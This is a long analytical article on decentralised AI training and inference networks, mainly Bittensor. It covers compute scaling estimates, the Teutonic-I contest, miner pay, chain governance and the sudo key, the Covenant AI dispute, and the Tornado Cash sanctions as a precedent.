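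Epoch AI is more worried about other obstacles than about communication. It calculates that 4-bit numbers and sparser updates would let a setup like INTELLECT-1's train a model 8 times larger. Because a larger model also needs more text, training it would take about 64 times as much computation. Streaming the updates while training continues might allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would raise the total 256-fold, from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. That is still some way short of Grok 4, but far more than any decentralized run so far.

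Finding enough chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI estimates an upper limit from earlier projects that used other people's computers. Folding@home, a volunteer protein project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 or Llama 3. The comparison favors the networks, because Folding@home's computers ran separate simulations and never had to combine their results in one model.

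Bitcoin gives a higher ceiling for how large these networks could grow. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, based on one mining company's costs and the network's total speed. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI, so the comparison is about how much money strangers will spend on hardware if a token pays them to run it. $30 billion would build roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which was still frontier scale at the end of 2025.

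In principle, enough chips already exist for the networks to catch up. Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s across the product lines of NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. One of the largest data centres, Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of that total. Many chips may also stand idle for long periods, but their owners can rent them to somebody else or save them for the next busy period, so a network would have to make a better offer. Epoch AI thinks that decentralised projects could reach only a fraction of this stock and doesn't estimate how much.

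Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and that, with longer training times as well, their training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. It says the current growth could therefore last three to six years, but this doesn't fit its own growth rate of 20 times a year. At that rate, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Three to six years would be about right for growth of 4 times a year, which is how fast the gap is shrinking, so Epoch AI may have used that rate by mistake.

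The correction makes the outlook worse for the networks. Even a network with as much hardware as Bitcoin, growing 20-fold a year, would reach its ceiling in late 2028. By then frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold, and the gap would still be about 20-fold. It would then widen again unless frontier growth slowed or the ceiling rose. Better chips or investment above $30 billion could raise the ceiling, but the labs would be buying the better chips too.

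Epoch AI does not expect the networks to catch up with the frontier this decade. Even if they kept growing without interruption, they would need until 2031, and Epoch thinks they are unlikely ever to gather as much computing power as frontier developers use. The companies with the most chips have little reason to contribute them, because they can afford data centres that train more efficiently. Even a training run as large as a frontier one would produce a somewhat weaker model, because the networked computers compress the data they exchange and exchange it infrequently.

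Epoch AI nevertheless expects the networks not to trail very far behind, because better algorithms and hardware will let them do more with the resources they have. This is a reason to expect the networks to reach today's capabilities eventually, but much less reason to expect them to catch up with the leading labs, which benefit from the same improvements.

### The runs of 2026

If the trend had held, the largest decentralised run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, apparently the largest run completed and documented that year, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already reported for 2025. One year is too short to overturn a trend that goes back to 2020, but the forecast needs five more years of 20-fold annual growth, and growth in 2026 appears to have fallen far short of that.

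Clark compared Covenant-72B's 160 or so chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for modern frontier models. He considered the run impressive but thought it mostly showed that distributed training could produce "some non-trivial models that have vague utility". His interest is largely political, because if such training caught up, a federation of smaller participants could work at the frontier alongside a few companies with enormous data centres. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that he calls distributed training a "political technology" for this reason.

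Clark can also imagine a more modest success, in which many of the models on people's own devices come from distributed training and the cloud mostly runs proprietary ones. A network wouldn't need frontier computing power for that, but it would have to make better small models than the ones companies already give away.

Other projects had not clearly gone further. The public version of 0G Labs' 107-billion-weight model was still in training in March. According to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*, Jon Durbin of Chutes demonstrated training a 176-billion-weight model in May across four sites connected over the internet. This was a test of the method, and Victor doesn't mention a finished model.

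### What became of the trillion-weight run

Steeves rebuilt Covenant's old subnet as Teutonic. According to TAO Daily, he wrote on Discord that Templar had needed its whole existence to reach 72 billion weights, and added, "We are going to train 1 Trillion". The first model on the new subnet, launched on 13 April 2026, had 0.9 billion weights.

BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-weight run would take place in mid-to-late May. It described the plan as a research-level engineering challenge with a deadline suited to marketing. The timing suited investors, because the US securities regulator was considering a fund that would hold TAO and a decision was due in August.

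The arithmetic was forbidding. Suppose the subnet had trained a trillion-weight model of the same type as Covenant-72B, on no more text:

6 × 1 trillion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The miners would have needed 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second to finish in four weeks. That is about 45 times Templar's average speed and more than Folding@home's peak speed. Developers would also normally train a model that size on much more text.

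The run does not appear to have happened, as no finished model or progress report has surfaced. The subnet worked on much smaller models instead. By late April it had completed one with 1 billion weights and started one with 3.3 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. In June, TAO Daily described work on a model with 24 billion.

In August the Hugging Face user greyAll presented a 110-billion-weight model as a starting point for the subnet in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. Its weights were still random numbers, so nobody had begun to train it. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each text token passes through only some of the weights, here about 7.3 billion. Training it would take about a tenth as much computation per token as training Covenant-72B, although it has more weights. If Teutonic later announces that it has trained a 110-billion-weight model,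 it may not have used more computation than the Covenant-72B run.

### Teutonic-I

Teutonic completed a model called Teutonic-I through a contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The model has 8.6 billion weights, although its publisher markets it as a 10-billion model.

The contest worked differently from Templar. Each miner downloaded the current best model, called the king, trained it further on text and hardware of their choice, and submitted the result as a challenger. The evaluator gave both models the same passages of 2,048 tokens and measured how much lower the challenger's loss was on each. It then resampled these differences 10,000 times to estimate how much of the average advantage could be due to luck. The challenger became king only if a cautious estimate of its advantage exceeded 0.0015.

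Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels. At a significance level of 0.001, luck should account for no more than about two of these wins. The test is therefore strict, but it measures only how well a model predicts the contest's own text. The organisers named the 191st king as the best model, although 12 later challengers beat the reigning king. The organisers also changed the mix of test text during the contest, so a later king was probably not always a better model in general.

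The miners took turns improving one model and never pooled their computers to train it. This method needs no fast connection between miners, so it avoids most of the difficulties that Templar had to solve. But each challenger has to fit on one miner's machines, as in the old contest on Subnet 9. More than nine in ten challengers lost, so the training that went into them added nothing to the final model. Scaling this method to a trillion weights would require individual miners who could each train a model of that size.

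The reported scores are surprisingly good. Teutonic-I averages 62.3 percent on 11 tests, against 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many weights. Teutonic-I scores higher on every test except HellaSwag, and gets 75.3 on MMLU against 67.1. A smaller model can outscore a larger one because training text and methods have improved a great deal, and because a small model can train on more text for the same cost.

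There are several reasons to wait before believing the results. Dendrite Holdings acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced them, and it hasn't published the test settings needed to do so. The files that convert text into tokens are also missing, so outsiders must work out which ones to use before they can run the model. The company hasn't named the contest's 12 datasets or documented whether they contained questions from the tests. The comparison includes no model from a large AI company, so it doesn't show whether Teutonic-I beats the small models that people can already download.

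It is also unclear what model the miners started from, because *Teutonic-I 10B* doesn't identify the first king. Its table includes Quasar 10B, a model of the same architecture that averages only 43.3 percent. If the contest began there, the miners achieved a lot in ten weeks. However, *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, which describes a chat version still in training around the start of September, traces the architecture to Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Using a company's design is normal and doesn't mean using its trained weights. But without knowing where the starting weights came from, nobody can determine how much of the result belongs to the miners or estimate the total computation.

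### What Bittensor can pay its miners

Miners buy or rent their own hardware, so in the long run the amount they can use depends largely on what the network pays them. A rough annual budget is:

TAO issued per day × 365 × price of TAO × miners' share

Bittensor has issued 3,600 TAO a day since the halving in December 2025, and miners receive 41 percent by default. TAO traded at $250 in late October 2026, according to CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca*. By 16 November it had dropped to $192.07, according to Brooks (2026) in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*.

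| Date | Price of TAO | All new TAO, per year | Miners' 41 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | $272 | $357 million | $147 million |
| Late October 2026 | $250 | $329 million | $135 million |
| 16 November 2026 | $192 | $252 million | $103 million |

The last column is approximate because miners earn alpha rather than TAO. They can exchange it for more than 41 percent of the new TAO if investors are buying alpha, and for less if everyone else is selling. An owner can also cut the miners' share to 33 percent. If every owner did so, miners would receive about $83 million at the November price.

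The budget is probably even lower by now. On 3 December, bitcoin fell as much as 15 percent in a day after American officials and technology companies warned that AI was creating new threats to encryption. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade* reports that digital tokens lost about $170 billion in total value in 24 hours. Speculators had already been leaving crypto for AI stocks. Brooks, too, attributes TAO's November fall to a wider retreat from crypto rather than to any change in Bittensor's technology. So the pay for AI work on the network can drop by a tenth overnight for reasons unrelated to the work.

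A gigawatt data centre costs about $30 billion by Epoch AI's figures, roughly 300 times what all of Bittensor's miners would earn in a year at November's price. Even Prime Intellect's $130 million funding round was larger than those annual earnings.

Renting would provide more chips for the money. If a powerful data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, a plausible round figure, $103 million would cover about 3,900 of them for a year. That is about 25 times as many as Covenant-72B used, but still below the tens of thousands at the bottom of Clark's range for frontier models. No single run gets the whole budget, because Bittensor divides it among 128 subnets. The developers estimate that the eight largest recipients would share 52.7 percent of new TAO after the emission gate. Each of these eight could pay its miners about $7 million a year on average, enough to rent around 260 chips. Covenant-72B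 was therefore about as large a run as one would expect a leading subnet to afford.

Miners may spend more than they earn if they expect the token to rise, and some already own hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Bitcoin's miners built up their $30 billion of equipment partly on such hopes, but they also had much more income. They receive about 450 new bitcoins a day, worth $8.6 billion a year even at the price of $52,452 after the December crash, or roughly 80 times what Bittensor pays its miners. If equipment grew in proportion to pay, Bittensor's miners would have about $360 million of it across all their tasks.

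More participants would not solve this. In October, CoinGape reported a protocol update that raises a subnet's capacity from 256 participants to 2,500, but they would all split the same total pay. The rate at which new TAO is issued is fixed until the next halving cuts it again, so the budget could grow 20-fold in a year only if the price of TAO rose 20-fold. From the first halving to mid-November 2026, the price fell by 29 percent.

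### Serving models that somebody else trained

These limits all apply less strongly to inference. A miner can download an open-weight model and serve it if it fits on the miner's hardware, however much the developer spent on training it.

Running a model takes much less memory than training it. A model compressed to 8 bits needs one byte per weight to run, plus some space for the requests in progress, while training needs about 16 bytes per weight. The weights of a trillion-weight model would take up about a terabyte, so one of the eight-chip servers that Covenant required of its peers could run it.

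Customers of a network can therefore use the best open-weight model within days of its release. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 such models are about four months behind the best models of any kind. Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, was roughly level with a model from 2023. A network that serves published models is thus months behind the frontier, while one that relied on its own training would be years behind. Post-training a published model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2, falls somewhere in between.

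Prime Intellect's more recent work shows how attractive published models have become. In two weeks, more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the company's software agent, Prime Agent, processing over 200 billion text tokens. Thomas and colleagues reported in October that the agents ran on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that Prime Intellect served but had not trained.

On Bittensor, the main example is Chutes. MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action*, an interview with Mark Basa, reports that Chutes processed 9.1 trillion text tokens between late 2024 and February 2026, and had 400,000 users by then. Basa founded Subnet.ai, which tracks Bittensor's subnets and promotes them to investors. The article also calls Chutes the top open-source provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing suppliers. BTC-ECHO attributes a similar claim to Grayscale, which sells a TAO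 investment product. Nobody independent appears to have audited the figures.

If they are right, Chutes averaged about 21 billion tokens a day. This is real use by the standards of crypto projects, and far more than that of Teutonic-I, which had 181 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. It is less impressive compared with commercial services. Thomas and colleagues say that Prime Agent alone processed more than 8 trillion tokens between its launch in August and 9 October, almost as many as Chutes handled in over a year.

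Basa says that very few of Chutes' users know they are on Bittensor, and that much of the money in its token is there for the returns. The first point is encouraging for the builders, because customers who don't know about the network presumably chose the service for its price or quality. But the price may depend on the token. Basa puts Chutes' share of the network's emissions at just under 20 percent, while CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* gave 9.3 percent in March. Even the lower share would be worth about $23 million a year at November's price. Chutes processed an average of roughly 8 trillion tokens a year up to February, so this support would come to around $3 per million tokens processed.

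That estimate is crude, because both usage and the rules for dividing TAO have changed since then, and some of the support goes to validators and the owner. Still, $3 is more than many providers charge for a million tokens from an open-weight model. Chutes' customers may be getting AI below cost, with buyers of TAO making up the difference, and the usage figures don't show how many would stay at full price.

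## Who can stop Bittensor today

A service like Chutes gets part of its income from newly created TAO, so it depends on the blockchain that creates TAO. Two organisations control that blockchain. The Rao Foundation runs the machines that add blocks, and three employees of the Opentensor Foundation share a key that can upgrade or pause the chain.

### The machines that add blocks

*Chain consensus*, in Bittensor's official documentation, describes how the approved machines, called authorities, add blocks under proof of authority. A program called Aura gives each authority its turn to produce a block. The authorities then vote through a second program, GRANDPA, which makes a block final once more than two thirds of the voting weight agrees. Anyone can run a computer that checks blocks and passes on transactions, but neither doing so nor owning TAO gives them a vote.

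According to Blockworks, the Rao Foundation operates the authorities, so it could stop the chain by disconnecting its own machines, without anybody else's signature. It wouldn't need to disconnect them all, because the chain can't finalize blocks once a third of the voting weight is missing. Outsiders couldn't replace the missing authorities, because changing the approved list takes a privileged transaction.

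### The sudo key

Privileged transactions need the sudo key. Three people, known as the Triumvirate, share the key, and any two of them can use it together. Blockworks reports, as of October 2026, that only they can upgrade the chain or pause it through its software. The Opentensor Foundation employs all three but hasn't published their names.

The power to upgrade Bittensor is greater than the power to pause it. An upgrade replaces the runtime, the program that calculates every balance and payment, so whoever controls upgrades can in principle change any of them. Bittensor stores the runtime on the chain, and the computers that follow the chain load each new version automatically. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), an official description of the July 2026 release, told the owners of these computers they didn't need to install anything to keep following the chain. In Bitcoin, by contrast,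 a change takes effect only on computers whose owners install it. Someone who dislikes a Bittensor upgrade can stop following the chain but can't keep the old rules in force.

TAO holders have no vote on upgrades. Older Bittensor documentation describes a Senate of validators with large stakes, whose majority also had to approve proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate's voting code, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, and Blockworks found no voting system in the runtime. The Triumvirate held the sudo key in April 2026, as it does now, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) said that month that governance had moved onto the chain and that no central entity could override it.

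Its members have used the key often. Bittensor's *Releases* lists six upgrades for July 2026 and five for August, none of which needed the agreement of the people whose income changed. These upgrades include the gate that sharply cut payments to most subnets.

The Rao Foundation also takes part in normal upgrades. Its *Runtime 452 (proposed)* describes a procedure with two approvals, one from the foundation's automated build system and one from the Triumvirate. Anyone can rebuild the program from the public code and check that it matches the one the signers are approving, which protects against a tampered upgrade. The procedure may not otherwise limit the signers much, because Blockworks describes the sudo key itself as an account that two of the three Triumvirate members can operate.

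### What a pause would stop

If the chain stopped, nobody could transfer or stake TAO on it, swap alpha, register a new miner or submit scores. The chain would also stop creating tokens, so miners would miss roughly $2 million in a week at mid-November's price. Because the chain creates TAO block by block, a pause would only postpone these payments, but miners would still have to pay for electricity and rented machines in the meantime.

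The AI work happens off the chain, so a miner on Chutes could keep answering questions, and peers in a training run could keep exchanging files as long as somebody coordinated them. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights would still have it. An exchange could let its customers keep trading TAO with one another, since it records those trades in its own books.

A pause therefore mainly affects miners' pay. An app with paying customers could pay its miners in ordinary money instead, if it had a way to do so and earned enough to replace the tokens. A subnet with no customers could offer its miners only the hope of a restart.

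Whoever controls upgrades could also install a new runtime that stops payments to one subnet and leaves the other 127 alone. That subnet's miners would then have a good reason to move to another. None of these measures would delete a model or switch off a miner's server.

### The halt of July 2024

The Opentensor Foundation stopped the chain's transactions on 2 July 2024, after a thief began emptying users' wallets. The attack had begun in May, when somebody used leaked credentials to publish a fake version of Bittensor's software on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), a first-hand account by a team that helped with the response, reports that the attacker had changed only the file that handles wallets. The fake version sent copies of users' keys to the attacker when they unlocked them to stake or transfer tokens.

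The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reproduces the foundation's published timeline of the theft. The thief began moving funds at 7:06 pm UTC, and the foundation noticed an abnormal volume of transfers at 7:26. At 7:41, 35 minutes after the theft began, the foundation stopped transactions by putting the machines that maintained the chain behind a firewall, so that no other computer could connect to them. By then the thief had about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

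The foundation put the chain's authorities behind a firewall and called this "safe mode". Whoever runs those machines can do this without the sudo key. Bittensor's *Chain Release Notes* describe a separate software function, also called safe mode, that lets someone with administrative privileges, such as the holder of the sudo key, limit the whole chain to a few kinds of transaction for a set period.

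Normal service took days to return. On 4 July, a block explorer, a website that displays the chain's records, showed no transactions for about 35 hours. TAO kept trading on exchanges, where its price had fallen 15 percent the day before. ChainCatcher (2024) reported on 5 July that the Opentensor Foundation was still working to restore the chain. The chain reopened in stages, and the foundation later announced that all types of transaction would be available again.

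The foundation said the blockchain itself had no flaw. To protect some users from a thief who had their keys, the foundation froze everyone's tokens, which probably prevented further losses. Users who had never installed the fake package were not consulted, and they could not move their money either.

The chain has also frozen by accident. Shin's *The Bittensor Halt* dates this freeze to 20 May, at block 5,611,658. The year must be 2025, because the chain started in March 2023 and that many 12-second blocks take a little over two years. Shin's subtitle, "Centralization Saves the Day?", suggests that it helps to have a few people who can agree on a repair.

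### Who controls a subnet and the software

A subnet's owner writes its scoring rules and can usually end the subnet's work by changing them. Validators could ignore the owner and run other scoring software, since the chain accepts their scores without checking which program produced them. They would still need to agree on what to run.

Until July 2026 other token holders had no way to take a subnet from its owner. Under the rule that Arbos describes, they can now do so once the subnet is a year old, by locking its alpha for a long time. The chain gives each lock a score called conviction, which grows towards the amount locked. For a lock of L tokens that the holder does not unwind, the conviction after t days is:

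conviction = L × (1 − e^(−t / 43))

The score reaches 63 percent of the locked amount after 43 days and 86 percent after 86. At first, when the combined conviction of all lockers passed 10 percent of a subnet's alpha, the account with the most conviction became the owner. Since August, a single account has to reach 18 percent, according to Bittensor. If the supply of alpha stayed the same, somebody who locked 20 percent of it would need about 99 days to get there, and somebody who locked 30 percent would need about 39. A lock credited to the existing owner counts in full immediately, so an owner with enough alpha can respond to a challenge at the last moment.

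This makes owners easier to replace but leaves the Triumvirate above them. Privileged transactions can change the 43-day rate. In August one upgrade changed how the chain counted the alpha for this test, and the next raised the threshold to make takeovers expensive again. The holders of the sudo key can therefore change the terms of a takeover, even one already under way.

Control of the published software also moved in 2026. In April the Opentensor Foundation gave nine code repositories, including the main tools for using the network, to a new organisation called Latent 11. BlockEden.xyz objected that this left one organisation in control of the only such tools. By July, according to Arbos, the Rao Foundation's repository contained the chain, a new version of those tools, the documentation and the website. Blockworks still credits a company called Latent Holdings with maintaining the tools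 and documentation, but that credit appears to be out of date.

An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so no publisher can withdraw it. But the publisher chooses what most users install next, and the 2024 theft shows how much harm one false release can do. A dissatisfied group could use the code to start a rival chain, but it would have to persuade miners, exchanges and investors that the new chain's tokens had value.

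### Covenant AI's charges against Steeves

Control of Bittensor became a public issue on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI announced it was leaving. Besides Templar, Covenant ran Basilica, a subnet that supplied computing power, and Grail, which did post-training. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, published a long statement on X. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes his main accusation, that the promise of a network without a controlling entity "is a lie".

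Dare said that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate in practice and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of four specific acts against Covenant:

- suspending the emissions of its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consulting it
- selling large amounts of its tokens, at moments chosen to put pressure on it

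The next day, Steeves denied having any power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his alpha in the three subnets because, he said, they weren't running and were withholding nearly all of their miners' pay. The sales had lowered the subnets' emissions, but only in the way anyone's sales would have. He put the sales at less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

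Steeves said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts in the channels because Dare was removing honest criticism, and had later restored the ability. He said Dare had closed his own channels. Steeves also said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant, and he did not answer the accusation that he controlled the Triumvirate.

Another subnet owner, who goes by Fish, took Steeves's side. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports Fish's claim that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given Dare the key to Templar for free, found him developers and once paid him a Christmas bonus of 2,000 TAO. Fish put the disputed sale at about 5 percent of Steeves's holdings, while Steeves put it at less than 1 percent. Both can be correct, because Fish's figure is a share of the tokens Steeves held and Steeves's is a share of the money he had put in. If Fish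 is right about the help Steeves gave, Covenant's independence had always depended partly on support from Steeves, whom it was now accusing.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's statement, recovered to $294 and then dropped to about $262, 22 percent below its starting price. TAO Daily cites estimates that subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in value. Two weeks later, TAO was trading at around $242.

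### What the blockchain's records can settle

The clearest records concern Dare's own tokens. Within hours of the announcement, a wallet that community members identified as his swapped nearly all its subnet tokens for TAO. Two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, account for almost all of the total, which TAO Daily valued at more than $10 million. The wallet held about 37,213 TAO afterward, so the evidence doesn't show that its owner had already sold the TAO for dollars. The swaps would have pushed down the price of the three subnets' tokens for the remaining holders.

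Many Bittensor supporters called this a rug pull, crypto slang for founders who take the money and abandon their investors. The size and timing of the swaps justify the anger, but they have no bearing on whether Dare was right about Steeves. Someone who believed one man could ruin his project would also have had a reason to get out.

The emissions charge is harder to judge because both men may have been describing the same events. In April a subnet's share of new TAO still depended on the net flow into it, so any large investor who sold the subnet's alpha lowered that share. Steeves could therefore have reduced Covenant's emissions by selling, without any special power, as he said, and Covenant could still have felt this as a punishment.

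An analyst could check whether this explanation is enough, because the chain records every sale, every privileged transaction and the pay that each subnet withheld from its miners. The analyst could compare the fall in the three subnets' emissions with the fall that the sales should have caused, and look for any privileged transaction aimed at those subnets. TAO Daily's published evidence concerned Dare's tokens and did not include this comparison.

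The chain has no record of other parts of the dispute. Moderation of a chat channel takes place on the chat company's servers. The chain records when a sale happened and can show which keys approved an upgrade, but it doesn't show why the seller sold or who persuaded the keyholders.

Steeves himself later gave the best evidence about who controls Bittensor. In a June essay, summarised in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he acknowledged that Bittensor was not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is, and that he directed its development with a small group of trusted engineers. He thought that AI moved too fast for democratic decisions. According to Blockworks, the Rao Foundation, which runs the authorities, has named no officer except Steeves. This supports much of what Dare said about where decisions were made, but it doesn't prove that Steeves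 controls the Triumvirate's votes or that he punished Covenant.

### Covenant's subnets after it left

The subnet that Covenant had used for training continued after Covenant left. It kept its place on the network, its token and the rules for paying its miners. Under Steeves it became Teutonic, which launched its first model four days after Dare's statement and completed Teutonic-I in August. At an ordinary company, suddenly losing the team that ran a project would probably have ended it, or at least interrupted it for longer.

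But Bittensor's co-founder revived it, and by Fish's account he had also built the original. The case shows that a subnet can survive the loss of its owner when the network's most influential member wants it to. It gives little evidence of what would happen if he left too, or if he opposed the revival. Covenant's joint training method also didn't survive the change.

How the subnet changed hands is unclear. The conviction rule can't explain the change, because the rule had no effect on ownership until July. Covenant may have handed over the owner's key, or the validators may have started running new scoring software without it. The Triumvirate could also have reassigned the subnet. The answer matters for resilience because only the second possibility would mean that participants had carried on without permission from the old owner or the keyholders.

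The other two subnets had a less certain future. Just after the exit, TAO Daily reported only that Steeves wanted to let their token holders choose new managers. He presented the episode as an opportunity and predicted that subnets would run without a leader. A week later, he introduced the conviction rule, which came out of this idea, at a meeting.

The rule might have softened Dare's exit if he had locked his tokens. When a holder unwinds a lock, the tokens become available gradually, with about 63 percent free after 130 days. On the first day an owner could sell less than 1 percent of them, and investors would see that the unwinding had begun. But owners don't have to lock everything. One who keeps most of his tokens unlocked can still sell them in an evening, though keeping them unlocked makes him easier to replace.

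### The plan to give up control

In the broadcast where he announced that he had stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive, Steeves said that Bittensor could not be called unstoppable while a small group controlled the chain, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. Bittensor's developer documentation lists three powers that the founders' organisation has to hand over together: adding blocks, using the sudo key, and deciding what changes to make.

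The dates for doing so have moved:

| Announced | Target | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Several organisations run the chain's machines within six months | Not done; the new estimate is within about a year |
| February 2026 | Votes on upgrades before the end of 2026 | Not in any release so far, nor in those announced as next |
| May 2026 | Votes on upgrades by summer | Missed |
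| June 2026 | The founders' group gives up its keys within about 18 months, or by around December 2027 | Pending |

In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* described the first version of the voting system as complete. But Taostats' *Governance* (2026) reported on 11 June that the code was unfinished and had not reached even the developers' test network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, still listed the system as undeployed.

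#### Choosing who adds blocks

The first planned change is nominated proof of stake. TAO holders would use their tokens to back candidates to run the chain's machines, and operators would be drawn from the candidates with the most support. The Rao Foundation could then no longer stop the chain by disconnecting its own computers, unless holders had given it a third of the voting weight. The owners of a few wallets hold much of the stake, so they might still choose most of the operators.

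This change wouldn't affect the sudo key. With this change alone, independent operators would add the blocks, but the Triumvirate could still pause the chain or replace the software those operators run.

#### Voting on upgrades

Under the second change, the Triumvirate would lose the sudo key but vote first on each proposal. Up to 20 appointed proposers would submit changes. The Triumvirate would have seven days to consider each one, and two votes in favour would send it on. Then 16 owners of leading subnets and 16 holders with large stakes would have a day or two to react. The proposal would take effect unless at least 51 percent of them opposed it.

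If all 32 seats belonged to different people and the percentages applied to all of them, cancelling a change would take 17 votes. Neither the 16 subnet owners nor the 16 stakeholders could cancel it alone. Not voting would in effect help the proposal pass.

The Triumvirate could no longer impose a change, but it could still block one. It could also block the replacement of its own members, which would go through the same process and need the approval of two of the three existing members. According to Learn Bittensor, the second vote adds no check until people fill its seats. The stakeholders' seats must stay empty for about the first 30 days while the chain measures the candidates' stakes.

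A pause would also take longer than the 15 minutes the foundation needed in July 2024. Under the new rules, two members of the Triumvirate could approve a pause quickly, but it would then wait about a day unless 24 of the 32 people in the second group (75 percent) voted to skip the delay. A thief with stolen keys could do a lot of damage in that time. The operators of the chain's machines might still agree to disconnect them, which would be faster but would again bypass the voters.

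Voters may also want to stop particular subnets. In February, Steeves suggested that one of the first uses of the system could be to cut off emissions to subnets that exploit the network, and he accused Subnet 104 of doing so. A majority would then have the power to cut off selected subnets, a power that Dare accused one man of using.

#### Throwing away the keys

The Opentensor Foundation, which employs the three signers, also plans to dissolve itself. This would not by itself end the signers' power, because they would still hold the key until they transferred it to the new voting system or destroyed it.

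Steeves has made the last step conditional on several other changes, including better incentives for validators and the removal of teams that only extract money from the network. Some of these changes, such as the conviction rule, are finished. Removing extractive teams is harder because someone first has to decide which teams they are. In his essay, Steeves also said he does not listen to people who use decentralisation as a shield for such behaviour. As long as he decides who counts as extractive, he can decide that the network is not ready.

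He justifies the delay by comparing Bittensor with Bitcoin, whose anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, led it for about two and a half years before leaving. By December 2027, Bittensor will have been running for almost seven years.

TAO Daily describes the final state as a network that no group can change but that keeps improving faster than any company, two claims that are hard to reconcile. If the voting system survives, a majority of a few dozen people could still change or stop the chain. If the developers instead remove every way to change it, nobody could pause it during a theft, and repairing a freeze like the one in 2025 would require the chain's operators to agree on new software and install it themselves.

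## Acting on the operators, the token and the chain

If Bittensor's founders give up the sudo key as planned, no government could order anyone to pause the chain, but governments could still act against the people and businesses the network needs. They have already done this to other blockchain systems that had no central operator or claimed to have none.

### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see every transfer. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a smart contract that pools it with other people's deposits. Later the user enters a secret password to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposited into the pool, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing who made the withdrawal.

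On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. It said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. The developers had permanently given up their power to change the pools in 2020, so neither they nor the Treasury could remove them. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly use before and after the announcement, with data from January 2020 to December 2023:

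| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The figures don't account for the wider crypto slump of 2022, so the sanctions may not explain the whole fall. But use dropped sharply right after the announcement, and TORN, a token that lets holders vote on some project decisions, lost about 60 percent of its value within days.

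The pools never stopped working. Brownworth and colleagues suggest that people used them less because the main websites went offline and some exchanges blocked transfers involving the sanctioned addresses. Users could still send money directly to the contracts, but they would need more technical skill and might have trouble cashing out.

Money returned after an initial rush of withdrawals. In three of the four ether pools, average deposits were higher after the sanctions than before. The fourth pool, for deposits of 100 ether, held most of the money, and its average balance fell by about 4,300 ether, more than the other three gained together. Tornado Cash therefore remained useful for hiding small sums, but large sums had fewer other deposits to hide among.

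Ethereum's operators also had to decide whether to process the banned transactions. Specialised firms called builders assemble most of Ethereum's blocks and choose which transactions go into them. At first many builders kept including the banned ones. After a trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, most large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. By December, one firm, Titan Builder, handled almost all of those that large builders still included. It had built about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year.

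This dependence on one firm was fragile, as the paper says, but a transaction needs only one willing builder. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a firm that builds a tenth of the blocks could include a transaction in about two minutes on average.

### The appeal ruling and the end of the sanctions

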